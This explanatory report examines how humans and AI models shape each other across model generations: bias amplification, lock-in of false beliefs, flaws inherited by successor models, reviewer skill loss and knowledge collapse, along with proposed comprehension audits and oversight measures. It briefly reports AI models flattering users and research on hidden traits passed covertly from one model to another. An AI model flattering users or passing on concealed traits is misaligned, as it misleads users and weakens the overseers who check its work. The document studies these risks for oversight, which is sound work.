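Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more happy or more sad on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. Then a new group of people did the task. Each person answered, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50 per cent to 56 per cent on average,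 and to 61 per cent by the last round. The new group ended up more biased than the people whose answers had trained the classifier, though never as biased as the classifier itself.

When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow. People also deferred less to each other, switching their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the classifier but 11 per cent with a person. When the researchers presented a person's answers as an AI's, people switched in 32 per cent of disagreements, so believing that an answer came from an AI accounted for much of the deference.

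The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When labels are hard to predict, a system can improve its score by leaning towards the more common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this by giving the classifier correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", and it learned a 3-point tilt. When they gave it random labels with the same tilt, it chose "more sad" every time. People who rate AI answers often disagree too, so a slight preference that most of them share, such as for longer answers, could grow in a model trained on their ratings. But the experiment didn't test a language model, which is very different from this classifier.

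The same process can improve people's judgement. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate on their own, while those who worked with a biased one became more biased and underestimated how much it had influenced them. The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. People who saw some of these pictures became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager.

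Flattery may make this route worse. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading AI models often flattered users and that this made people trust and prefer the models more. If raters prefer the flattering answer, training on their ratings will make the next model flatter more.

Judgements labelled as human sometimes come from a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid online workers to summarise medical abstracts. From keystrokes and the style of the text, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. This was one small task, and one that people would naturally give to a chatbot. But a company that buys such work gets an older model's output labelled as human. The mislabelling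 also weakens the remedy for model collapse, which depends on knowing which data came from people.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and AI already learn from each other in a feedback loop. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence will do little to change.

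Suppose an engineer tells a model that a certain training setting works best. Her company trains the next model on conversations like this one, and the next model recommends that setting. She takes the recommendation as a second opinion, although it is partly her own. She becomes more confident and says so, and the company trains the model after that on what she said, so the same evidence has influenced both her and the model twice.

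Qiu and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model in which many people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. In every round each person takes a new measurement, tells the AI what they now believe and hears its combined estimate. Two quantities describe trust. One is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and the other is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. The group locks in to a false value when

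number of people × AI's weight on each person × each person's weight on the AI > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side is enough to push it above 1. New measurements don't correct the group, because they add a steady amount of evidence each round while the loop multiplies the group's existing confidence.

The weak point is the assumption that the AI's trust in each person doesn't fall as the group grows. If an AI system learning from 100 people gave each a hundredth of the weight, the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall in larger groups. They also mention opposing forces, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. Such abilities are plentiful in AI research when a quick experiment can settle the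 question.

The researchers also used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people discussing contested questions with a central authority. The authority secretly built its views from theirs, and the simulated people's opinions converged. This shows that the process can work in ordinary language, but language models told to trust an authority may be easier to sway than people.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. After OpenAI released new versions, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. Qiu and colleagues see this as the first real-world evidence of the loop, but they also found cases in which variety increased. A new release can change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for, which could reduce the variety without changing anyone's beliefs. The hypothesis also concerns false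 beliefs, and a fall in variety doesn't show that people came to believe anything false.

### What has turned up in released models

Some of these experiments used commercial models. Cloud and colleagues, for example, found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But they planted the trait themselves, which is different from finding that a released model inherited a flaw by accident.

In December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that often introduced itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included ChatGPT's answers. The flaw was harmless, and people noticed it because the name ChatGPT appeared in the model's output. If a model inherited a tendency to overlook a certain kind of bug, the source would be much harder to trace, because the model could also have learned it from human code.

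To prove that a flaw came from an older model, a developer would ideally train the new model twice, once with the older model's contribution and once without it. This is cheap for a small model but extremely expensive for a flagship, so the lack of confirmed cases in production is only weak evidence that inheritance is rare. Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound" as these models build their successors. It presents this as one possible future and describes another in which models solve problems that people haven't been able to solve.

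### When a newer model repairs the flaw

A stronger model can also find mistakes that earlier ones left behind. The nearest example from a company's daily work is Anthropic's automated reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Anthropic attributes that code to its engineers, so the bugs were people's mistakes rather than an older model's. But the method doesn't depend on who wrote the code, and a company can run each new model over everything its predecessors wrote. In Chen and colleagues' trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early Claude Opus 4.8 to misbehave less, which shows that one model can also help correct another's behaviour.

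Hidden traits require other methods. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify an inherited trait from how training changed the student, without access to the data. It works on changes made with LoRA, so a developer would need another method for a model trained from scratch. Rewriting the data might also help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. However, when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived in one family of small models.

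Developers can also screen the data before training. Myakala and Namburi's tool checks for signs of synthetic text, such as a narrow vocabulary and missing rare phrases. It can't identify which examples contain a flaw, and they warn that removing too much text could also do harm.

How well a newer model can repair a flaw depends on whether it shares the flaw. In the earlier example, an agent's program threw out most of the Welsh documents in a training set. A model trained on what was left would judge Welsh text poorly, and if it graded its successor's Welsh, it could pass the weakness on. But it could still read the program, notice that the comparison method makes most Welsh pages look alike, and fix the method.

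## Do the losses grow with each generation?

People have fewer mistakes to catch when a model repairs its predecessor's, but more when it inherits them, perhaps just as they are practising less and reading less of the code. If the next model inherits mistakes too, and people keep practising and reading less, the losses could grow with each generation.

### The argument, step by step

When a model improves, people give it more of the work. They then practise less and get worse at checking what it produces, so more of its flaws reach the next model. But the next model still performs better overall, so people give it even more work, and the cycle repeats with people less able to check the work and more flaws already passed on.

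Ibrahim and colleagues describe a smaller loop among ordinary users. People who let AI do their thinking may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems alone, and then find it harder to judge how much to trust the AI. The argument about AI development also involves a series of new models, each of which can inherit flaws people missed in the last one.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that people hand over more work as models improve, which Anthropic's own ratings support. The claim that AI developers lose skill as a result relies on studies of people in other fields, such as doctors.

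People now check a smaller share of the work, but at the business software company that roughly tripled its number of changes, reviewers seem to have lacked time rather than ability. Checking can therefore decline, and the cycle could start, without anyone losing skills.

The idea that more flaws get through as a result is mostly an assumption. That company's code didn't get noticeably worse. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. The experiments with planted traits don't show how often accidental flaws pass to the next model either.

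In the last step, good performance leads people to delegate more. But if inherited flaws made the new model noticeably worse, people would trust it less and take some of the work back, which would slow the cycle. So the argument works only for flaws that people don't notice in the model's everyday performance, such as a weakness in Welsh or a habit of overlooking one kind of bug.

### An example with invented numbers

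The following example shows how the steps could fit together. All its values are invented, and none is an estimate for a real laboratory.

A team works through four AI generations. S is its skill at spotting flaws, where 1 means it catches every flaw in the changes it reads, and *a* is the share of the work that AI does. From one generation to the next, skill changes as follows:

next S = S × (1 − 0.3*a*) + 0.2 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − S)

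The first part of the formula is the skill lost through disuse. A team that gave AI all its work would lose 30 per cent of its skill per generation. The rest is the skill people relearn through the work they still do themselves. A team that stopped using AI would regain a fifth of its lost skill per generation.

The number of changes doubles with each generation while the error rate halves from 10 per cent, so there are always 100 flaws to find. People read a smaller share of the changes each time.

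| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Team's skill | 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of changes people read | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Flaws caught | 80 | 56 | 32 | 12 |
| Flaws missed | 20 | 44 | 68 | 88 |
| Flaws missed if the error rate falls to a quarter each time | 20 | 22 | 17 | 11 |

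In generation 3, for example, people read the changes that contain 40 of the 100 flaws. They catch 81 per cent of those 40, or about 32, and miss about 68 of the 100.

The outcome depends on whether AI becomes reliable faster than the volume of work and people's inattention grow. If the error rate halves each generation while the volume doubles, the number of flaws stays the same, but the team misses more of them as its checking declines. If the error rate falls to a quarter each generation, the team ends up missing fewer flaws than at the start, even though its people have become much worse at checking.

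Most of the damage in this example comes from reading a smaller share of the changes. If the team kept all its skill, it would still miss 80 flaws in generation 4. If it lost skill as in the table but kept reading 80 per cent of the changes, it would miss 50. It would then have to read 6,400 changes instead of 1,600, and 1,600 is already twice as many as it read in generation 1.

The team also can't easily tell whether things are getting better or worse. The number of flaws it catches falls from 80 to 12 if the error rate halves, and from 80 to 2 if the rate falls to a quarter. When the rate halves, the AI still produces as many flaws as before and needs no less checking. But a manager who saw only the number of flaws caught might reasonably conclude in both cases that the AI needed less.

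A count of flaws doesn't measure how serious they are. Eleven flaws that distort the next model's training data could do more harm than 88 mislabelled charts. It also leaves out flaws that models share, which an AI reviewer and the next model may both fail to detect.

The example also leaves out inheritance, in which missed flaws make the next model worse. Suppose each missed flaw caused half a new flaw in the next generation, in addition to the usual 100. If people always missed 20 per cent of flaws, the total would settle at about 111 per generation. If they missed 88 per cent, it would settle at about 179. The total would keep growing only if the missed flaws caused at least as many new flaws as the current generation had in total, much as an epidemic keeps spreading only if each case leads to at least one more. None of the research on inherited flaws gives the number of new flaws each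 missed flaw causes in AI development.

### A model of reasoning and knowledge

Jolakoski and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask what AI might do to people's general thinking ability. They divide it into reasoning in unfamiliar situations (X) and knowledge gained through learning and experience (Y). Without AI, the two change each year at these rates:

change in X = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

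change in Y = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

The terms with minus signs hold each ability back, and the last term in each line represents the help one ability gives the other. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the numbers to imitate normal ageing on an IQ-style scale. Between ages 20 and 60, reasoning falls from 100 to 88 and knowledge rises from 100 to 105. The abilities reach an equilibrium, where both rates of change are zero, close to those final values.

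AI can then raise or lower any of the four numbers that multiply X and Y. If R is AI's ability divided by people's, the size of AI's effect is a fraction R⁴ / (R⁴ + 1) of its maximum. The effect is small while AI is well below human level, reaches half its maximum when the two are equal, and levels off near the maximum as AI moves further ahead. Using one set of benchmark scores, Jolakoski and colleagues estimate R at 0.54, which gives AI 8 per cent of its maximum effect.

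Human ability also affects AI. AI's ability has a ceiling of K + 0.22X + 0.31Y, where K is the part that doesn't depend on human ability. If people's reasoning and knowledge decline, the ceiling falls too. But K stays the same, so AI can still become stronger relative to people, which increases its effect on them.

AI may hold back people's reasoning but also help them turn reasoning into knowledge. Both effects are measured here against the original numbers in the equations. If the harm is larger than the help, both abilities decline. If the help is between 1 and 1.89 times the harm, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. If the help is larger still, both rise, because the extra knowledge supports reasoning. With the harm set at 0.5, help of 0.25 lowers reasoning by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1 points, while help of 1.2 raises them by 2.3 and 12.2 points.

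The model also has a tipping point. Suppose AI can remove at most one and a half times what reasoning contributes to knowledge. As K increases, both abilities settle at lower levels, and people take longer to recover from small setbacks. When K reaches about 12, there is no positive level at which knowledge can settle.

The tipping point requires a very harmful AI. If AI weakens only that one contribution, its maximum effect must be at least 1.23 times the contribution for the tipping point to appear. At full strength, such an AI would make reasoning reduce a person's knowledge. Under other extreme assumptions, both abilities rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years, which Jolakoski and colleagues present only as a possibility within the model.

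They varied AI's effects by hand because they know of no record of people's abilities over several years of AI use. Their model describes one average person and leaves out reviewers, code and flaws. It shows that a gradual change could end in a sudden loss, but the same equations also allow AI to make people more capable, and we don't yet have data to determine which settings are realistic.

### Shared knowledge as a by-product

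Some of what developers know is shared across the profession, such as the common reasons training runs fail. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to this kind of general knowledge when AI solves people's individual problems.

One of their examples is a software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug, mainly to get her own system working again. A clear public explanation would help many other developers but do little for her. General knowledge is therefore largely a by-product of people solving their own problems. If AI fixes the system for her, she has less reason to investigate, and less general knowledge is produced.

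Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people need general knowledge to make any use of facts about a particular case. In their basic model, AI supplies only the facts about the case, and all new general knowledge comes from human effort. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If K now stands for how precisely people know the general facts, then

1 / next K = 1 / (K + new learning) + change in the world

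Suppose, again with invented numbers, that K is 4, new learning adds 1 and the world changes by 0.05. Learning raises K to 5. One divided by 5 is 0.2, adding 0.05 gives 0.25, and one divided by 0.25 is 4, so K ends where it started. If AI use cuts new learning to 0.5 and it stays there, K gradually falls to about 2.9. In the full model, learning falls further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own cases and put in less effort, which lowers K again.

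How far general knowledge falls depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value of this elasticity is 4, at which a 10 per cent drop in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below that value, general knowledge shrinks as AI gets more accurate but settles above zero.

If they react more strongly, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a high level of it, while one that starts with too little ends up with none. More accurate AI increases the amount a community needs at the start to avoid this collapse. Above a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses however much there was to begin with. A series of increasingly accurate models could therefore do little visible damage until one exceeded that accuracy.

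Several changes would weaken or reverse the result. Better ways to pool what people learn always help. If AI produces some general knowledge of its own, general knowledge falls to a low level instead of to zero. If people could keep adding to general knowledge however little they worked on their own cases, the mechanism would not operate at all. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that limiting AI's accuracy could make people better off in the long run.

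AI is most likely to produce reliable new knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as it can with formal proofs. A laboratory that can score its experiments quickly is therefore less exposed to this kind of collapse than a profession that gets feedback slowly.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge and points out that no one has measured the crucial elasticity. It also cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. That decline fits the theory, but people may be learning as much as before while sharing less in public.

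The model also has no older experts. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that it consists of identical groups of people who never overlap, and argues that overlapping generations would change its results on stability. In a laboratory, an engineer with fifteen years' experience can keep explaining why runs fail after newcomers have stopped finding out for themselves. This would delay the loss of this knowledge, and could prevent it if she taught enough newcomers before she left.

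### Who trains the next experts

Other economists study how experts pass on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down. The generations in their models are groups of people, so each lasts decades, while a generation of AI lasts months.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn only by working beside an expert and end up exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts hire first, so if there are as many novices as experts and each working expert needs four novices, the top quarter of experts train everyone. If automation does half of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only two novices, so the top half of experts train everyone.

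Output rises at once, because machines do some tasks better and more experts can work. Every novice still has a job, but some now learn from weaker experts and later become weaker mentors themselves, so the best methods spread more slowly. Ide concludes that automation can reduce long-run growth without reducing junior employment, so figures on junior hiring might not show the problem.

Novices would pay to work with the best experts, since the training raises their later earnings. But they have no savings and can't borrow against those earnings, so they can offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable.

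The result reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that the best of them take on more novices. New work that requires people would also help. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but nobody has yet tracked which mentors the affected juniors end up with. The evidence that mentors matter is better. Ide cites a study of a large company where younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

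Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask whether experts would still find it worthwhile to train juniors. Juniors traditionally pay for training by doing menial work for less than it is worth. AI now does much of that work very cheaply, so they have less to offer in return. But AI also makes trained people more productive, so experts have more to teach and more to gain from a trained assistant. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the result as "a race between the two" effects.

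In the later version of their paper, Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than about 2.72 times as much (the mathematical constant *e*), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter because the expert has less to sell, and further advances in AI could end it.

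Suppose the novice produces $100,000 worth of work a year and the trained person $300,000. The ratio is 3, so training is safe. The next AI generation raises the figures to $150,000 and $360,000. The trained person produces more than before, but the ratio has dropped to 2.4, so training is no longer guaranteed to be safe. If the trained person's output had risen to $450,000, the ratio would still be 3.

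A rich AI company could pay its senior staff to teach, so it doesn't depend on juniors' cheap labour as a law firm might. It still risks losing newly trained engineers to competitors. None of these economic models includes a flaw that passes from one AI model to its successor. They explain how the supply of capable people could shrink, but not whether the next AI model would be worse as a result.

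### If AI teaches as it works

AI could also slow the loss of skill by teaching people. Jolakoski and colleagues describe a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did about 48 per cent better on maths practice problems, but then scored 17 per cent lower than students without AI on a closed-book exam. Students who used a version of GPT-4 with guardrails, designed for tutoring, did even better on the practice problems and did not score significantly lower on the exam.

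The way AI helps evidently matters a lot. But students with the tutor did better during practice without doing clearly better in the exam, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI can avoid doing harm than that it builds skill. An engineer who wants a crashed run restarted is also less likely than a student to choose a tool that makes her work out the answer.

Teaching would help the invented team only a little, because people would still read only a fifth of the changes and couldn't catch flaws in the rest. If teaching halved the rate of skill loss, the team would miss 84 flaws in generation 4 instead of 88.

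### When a lost skill does no harm

Some losses wouldn't matter even if they continued. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of people who calculate more slowly in their heads because they have reliable calculators. The researchers worry more about people losing reasoning and judgement, which support many other abilities and which language models can't yet do reliably.

If the error rate falls to a quarter of its previous level with each generation, as in the last row of the table, the invented team loses more than a third of its skill but misses fewer flaws at the end. For that team, better AI makes up for the lost skill. But the team needs some way to know that the error rate has fallen that fast, and it can't tell from the number of flaws it catches alone. Somebody still has to be able to examine a sample of the work properly, including changes that nobody would otherwise read.

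### New models arrive faster than skills fade

The argument is about losses per AI generation, but people don't change at that pace. Suppose an expert's skill halves over three years without use and a new model arrives every four months. Nine models come out in that time, so her skill falls by only about 7 per cent from one to the next.

The invented team could lose up to 30 per cent of its skill per generation. At that rate, with a new model every four months, it would lose about two-thirds in a year. Only the colonoscopy result suggests a drop nearly as fast, and that drop may not have been a loss of skill.

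So fading skill probably can't explain much of what happens over the next few models. Reading habits and workloads can change within one or two generations, as they did at the company that set out to double its engineers' output. In the example, those changes alone increase the missed flaws from 20 to 80. Replacing models quickly therefore weakens the argument somewhat, but the changes that did the most damage in the example can still happen.

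Skill is also harder to notice losing when it declines gradually. A laboratory could test its staff after each new model and find almost no change, then discover after nine models that they had lost half their skill. By then the AI may no longer make the mistakes that staff once knew how to catch. If it still does, staff may take longer to relearn the skill than the laboratory takes to release another model.

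Other knowledge goes out of date as soon as a new model arrives. An engineer may learn over several months that her agent misreads one kind of log and tends to give up too early on another kind of experiment. The next agent may have two different weaknesses instead. She still remembers what she learned about the old agent, but it is no longer a good guide to where she should look for problems.

A newcomer has a different problem, because he may work with nine successive AI models in his first three years without ever tracing a crash himself. No single model has deprived him of much practice, but he still hasn't learned the skill. The economists' models of training are most relevant here, since the full effect appears only when people like him replace today's experts.

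Jolakoski and colleagues assume that AI reaches its ceiling almost immediately compared with human abilities, which take 20 to 60 years to settle in their model. They haven't tested what happens if both change at similar speeds. People might then adapt before AI reached its full effect, which could delay or prevent the tipping point.

Fast replacement can do harm in another way. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI that pools information and updates over time. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data improve learning across a wide range of situations if the AI updates slowly enough, but essentially none do if it updates too quickly. AI trained on local or specialised data improves learning in every situation the paper covers.

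Speed also matters for inherited flaws, which can pass between generations even if no one loses a skill. If a company releases a model every four months and takes a year to find a flaw in its training data, the flaw could already have passed to three successors.

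## What could keep people competent and in charge?

A company is more likely to find a flaw in its training data before three more models learn from it if someone on the staff knows how the data was produced. Anthropic and OpenAI report how much of the work agents do and how often people step in, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that these figures don't measure what the staff understand. They propose asking the staff directly.

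### Questioning the people responsible

In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a recent piece of research or engineering, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They then question whoever directed the work and accepted its results, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those people have to answer the questions even if hundreds of AI agents did most of the work.

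The auditors first study the code, results and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to learn what they should already know. The auditors ask questions for up to about ninety minutes. The contributors can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

No single person has to understand everything, but for each important question, at least one contributor must have an adequate answer. The table applies the three required levels to the hypothetical program that removed duplicate documents from a training set and threw out most of the Welsh documents.

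| Subject | Understanding required | What the auditors might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and how the team made its decisions | Thorough | How does the program decide that two pages are duplicates, and when does it get this wrong? |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity | How much data did the program remove, and did anyone look into why? |
| Inner workings of the trained model | No more than the field already has | Nothing that would require an explanation of why the model behaves as it does |

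The last row answers the objection that nobody can fully explain a large model. People can still explain the program that prepared its data.

The audits are better at finding ignorance than misplaced trust. The team would fail if nobody had read the change. An engineer who had read every line but didn't know how the comparison method treats Welsh would also fail once the auditors asked a follow-up question. But an engineer who understood the code and deferred to the agent's explanation of the missing data might well pass, because she could describe the design, and Bodkin and colleagues treat errors of scientific judgement as a matter for advice, not as failures of comprehension.

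A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a lesser gap by a deadline, or fail. A team with even one critical gap fails. The company must then stop developing the work and pause the release, even internally, of any system that depends on it until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

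### How many audits a laboratory needs

Suppose a share *f* of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10 per cent would fail an audit, the chance that 22 random audits all pass is 0.9 to the power of 22, or just under 10 per cent. So 22 audits give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the numbers for other cases.

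| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of contributions. If agents doubled a laboratory's output, auditors would still need to do only 22 audits, while reviewers who read every change would have twice as much to read. This is the strongest practical argument for the proposal, because the volume of AI work has overwhelmed ordinary review.

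A small sample can reveal widespread ignorance, but it will probably miss a single dangerous change. If the staff misunderstand one contribution in a thousand, 22 random audits have about a 2 per cent chance of including it, so the auditors would also pick some work because it is important or shows signs that nobody read it. The formula also assumes that they recognise every failure. If they notice only half, a true failure rate of 10 per cent looks like 5 per cent, and they need 45 audits instead of 22.

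Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about three months for two full-time auditors. It would also take about 150 hours of the laboratory's staff time, or about seven hours per audit. These estimates exclude the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and its systems. The direct cost is small for a company that spends billions on computing. A halt before a major release could cost far more, but the pilot wouldn't include one.

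### Objections to the audits

The audits could become superficial if the auditors lacked expertise, time or access. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors who are as technically skilled as the people they question and who stay long enough to learn the laboratory's systems. But few outsiders have that skill, and an auditor who depends on a laboratory for income or access has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection is a law that requires audits and doesn't let the laboratory choose its auditor.

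Another objection is that engineers could become scapegoats for a system they don't really control. Under the proposal, a failed audit can't count against anyone in a performance review, and an executive has to make sure the team fixes the problems. Those rules would help, though colleagues will still know whose answers delayed the release. Managers would also have to give the team enough time to understand its work, or engineers would take the blame for their managers' deadlines.

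Competition is harder to deal with. A laboratory that stops work after failing an audit loses time to rivals that don't run them, so it has a reason to lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also benefit from knowing when they have lost understanding, but they concede that a rule for all competitors would be the strongest safeguard.

The audits and their grading rules haven't been tested on a real team. A pilot that found no gaps would be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand everything or the auditors might have missed the gaps. To help tell which, the auditors could also question capable engineers who hadn't worked on the project and had only read an AI summary of it. If those engineers passed too, the audit would be a poor test of understanding.

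### How much understanding is enough

In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that people need to keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, for their oversight to be meaningful. They worry about a "Capability–Comprehension Gap", in which people get better results with AI while their own grasp of the work gets worse, and the good results hide the decline. Bodkin and colleagues adopted the threshold for their audits. As they summarise it, organisations would regularly test people without AI and act when anyone fell below the threshold.

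That threshold for understanding is hard to set. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), the right level depends on the person, what they need to understand and the purpose. A software practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* said that nobody may need to understand any line of a short-lived prototype, but that moving a database requires understanding every statement precisely. Another was comfortable not reading every line, as long as engineers could diagnose and reconstruct the system on demand.

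In AI research, the level of understanding required can also rise after the work is finished. An engineer might reasonably let an agent write a quick experiment that she only half understands. If it succeeds and the company adopts the method for its next flagship model, she needs to understand it better, but by then she may be working on something else.

The level also depends on how easily someone can check the result. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which take less work than producing the answer, from unbounded ones, which require real competence. For example, anyone who can multiply can check that two numbers are the factors of a third, but there is no such shortcut for deciding whether an experiment measured the right thing.

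The same paper cites research showing only a weak link between students' confidence that they had understood technical material and their actual understanding. So a laboratory can't set the threshold by asking people whether they feel in control. It could instead plant faults in real work, count the faults that people at each level of knowledge find, and require the level at which people find enough of them. It would have to repeat this test with new models, because the faults would change.

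### Measures that track people

An audit checks understanding at one moment, but Chan and colleagues suggest measures that a company could track continuously. Three of these measures concern what people do.

The first would record how researchers spend their time, using software that sorts their screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If agents doubled their output and the hours spent on review stayed the same, each piece of work would get half as much review time. The software can't distinguish thinking from idling, and it misses work done away from the screen, such as spotting a mistake during a walk. Staff may also object to an employer watching their screens.

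For high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run, Chan and colleagues propose asking the people involved whether AI produced the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted without much change. A company could add these questions to its existing approval form for runs. The answers would provide evidence about the part of AI R&D that otherwise leaves the least. But people may play down AI's role to protect their reputations, and the answers reveal so much about strategy that a company would probably share them only in confidence.

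The most informative measure, and the most laborious, comes from searching a random sample of AI-written code, analyses and monitoring logs for defects. The company would record how serious each defect was, when somebody found it and what review the work had received. In the invented team of four AI generations, the manager could see only that reviewers were catching fewer flaws, which could mean either that the AI had improved or that checking had worsened. A thorough search of a random sample would distinguish the two, because it would also find flaws the reviewers had missed.

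Even this can mislead, because companies tend to review their riskiest changes most carefully, so reviewed work may contain more defects than unreviewed work even when review helps. Searchers also find only the defects they can recognise. Bodkin and colleagues add that defects surface late and that none of these measures includes a level at which the company must stop.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a quicker test, which is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer notices them. A reviewer who misses some could take a break, change tasks or retrain. The researchers warn that employers could use such tests for surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on them without getting better at checking.

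### Ways of working that preserve skill

Tests can reveal skill loss, but only practice will prevent it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked the AI for explanations learned about as much as those who worked without it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) likewise found that in every session where the person ended up understanding the work, they had asked questions or guided the AI critically.

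There were only seven of those sessions, and the people in them completed 23 per cent of the task on average. Five of the seven were experts. Understanding therefore seems to take time that a novice with a deadline may not have. The study also cautions that asking questions in one session can help someone understand the work at hand but won't give them the wider knowledge they need for the next project.

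A second habit is to attempt the task first. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's. An engineer could write down what she thinks crashed the training run, then read the agent's diagnosis. This might take five minutes, and the record would later show whether her judgement was improving. If nobody looks at the record, she may stop making a real attempt and write "unclear" every time.

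Regular work without AI reduces output, but only by a limited amount. Suppose an engineer works four times as fast with agents and gives them up one day in ten. In ten days she does work that would take 37 days without agents, instead of 40, a loss of 7.5 per cent. However fast the agents become, the loss cannot exceed 10 per cent. The loss from keeping a person at every step has no such limit, because the person's share of the total time grows as everything else speeds up.

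No trial shows how much practice AI researchers need. Practising one day in ten would achieve little if the engineer saved her easiest jobs for it. She would do better to diagnose crashes that an agent had already solved, without seeing its answer. The project wouldn't have to wait for her, and she could compare her diagnosis with the agent's afterwards.

Newcomers need more than an occasional day of practice. A protected training post would reserve some real work for them, even though an agent could do it faster, and would give a senior colleague time to go through it with them. Garicano and Rayo's model suggests why a company might not offer such posts unprompted, since cheap AI makes a junior's routine work less valuable and a newly trained engineer can leave for a rival. A company could also fill the posts but let the juniors delegate everything, and then they wouldn't get the training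 it paid for.

Comprehension audits might help. When an expert leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the people who build on her work about two months to regain an understanding of any important system. That deadline gives managers a good reason to train a successor before the expert leaves.

### What pilots and reactor operators have to prove

Some professions already require people to keep practising and pass regular tests after they qualify, because they may not stay competent. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator has to pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years, and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay active. Airline pilots need recent take-offs and landings and regular checks in a simulator.

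Showing that the rules work is harder than their reputation suggests. Flying has become far safer over the decades in which they developed, but aircraft, weather forecasts and air traffic control have also improved. Comparing airlines with and without the checks would mean exempting some of them, which no regulator would allow.

In a 2013 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that pilots handled emergencies well when these arose just as they do in training, but less consistently when they came as a surprise. So recurrent training probably maintains the skills people rehearse, but prepares them much less well for the unexpected. This supports giving short notice and asking follow-up questions in a comprehension audit.

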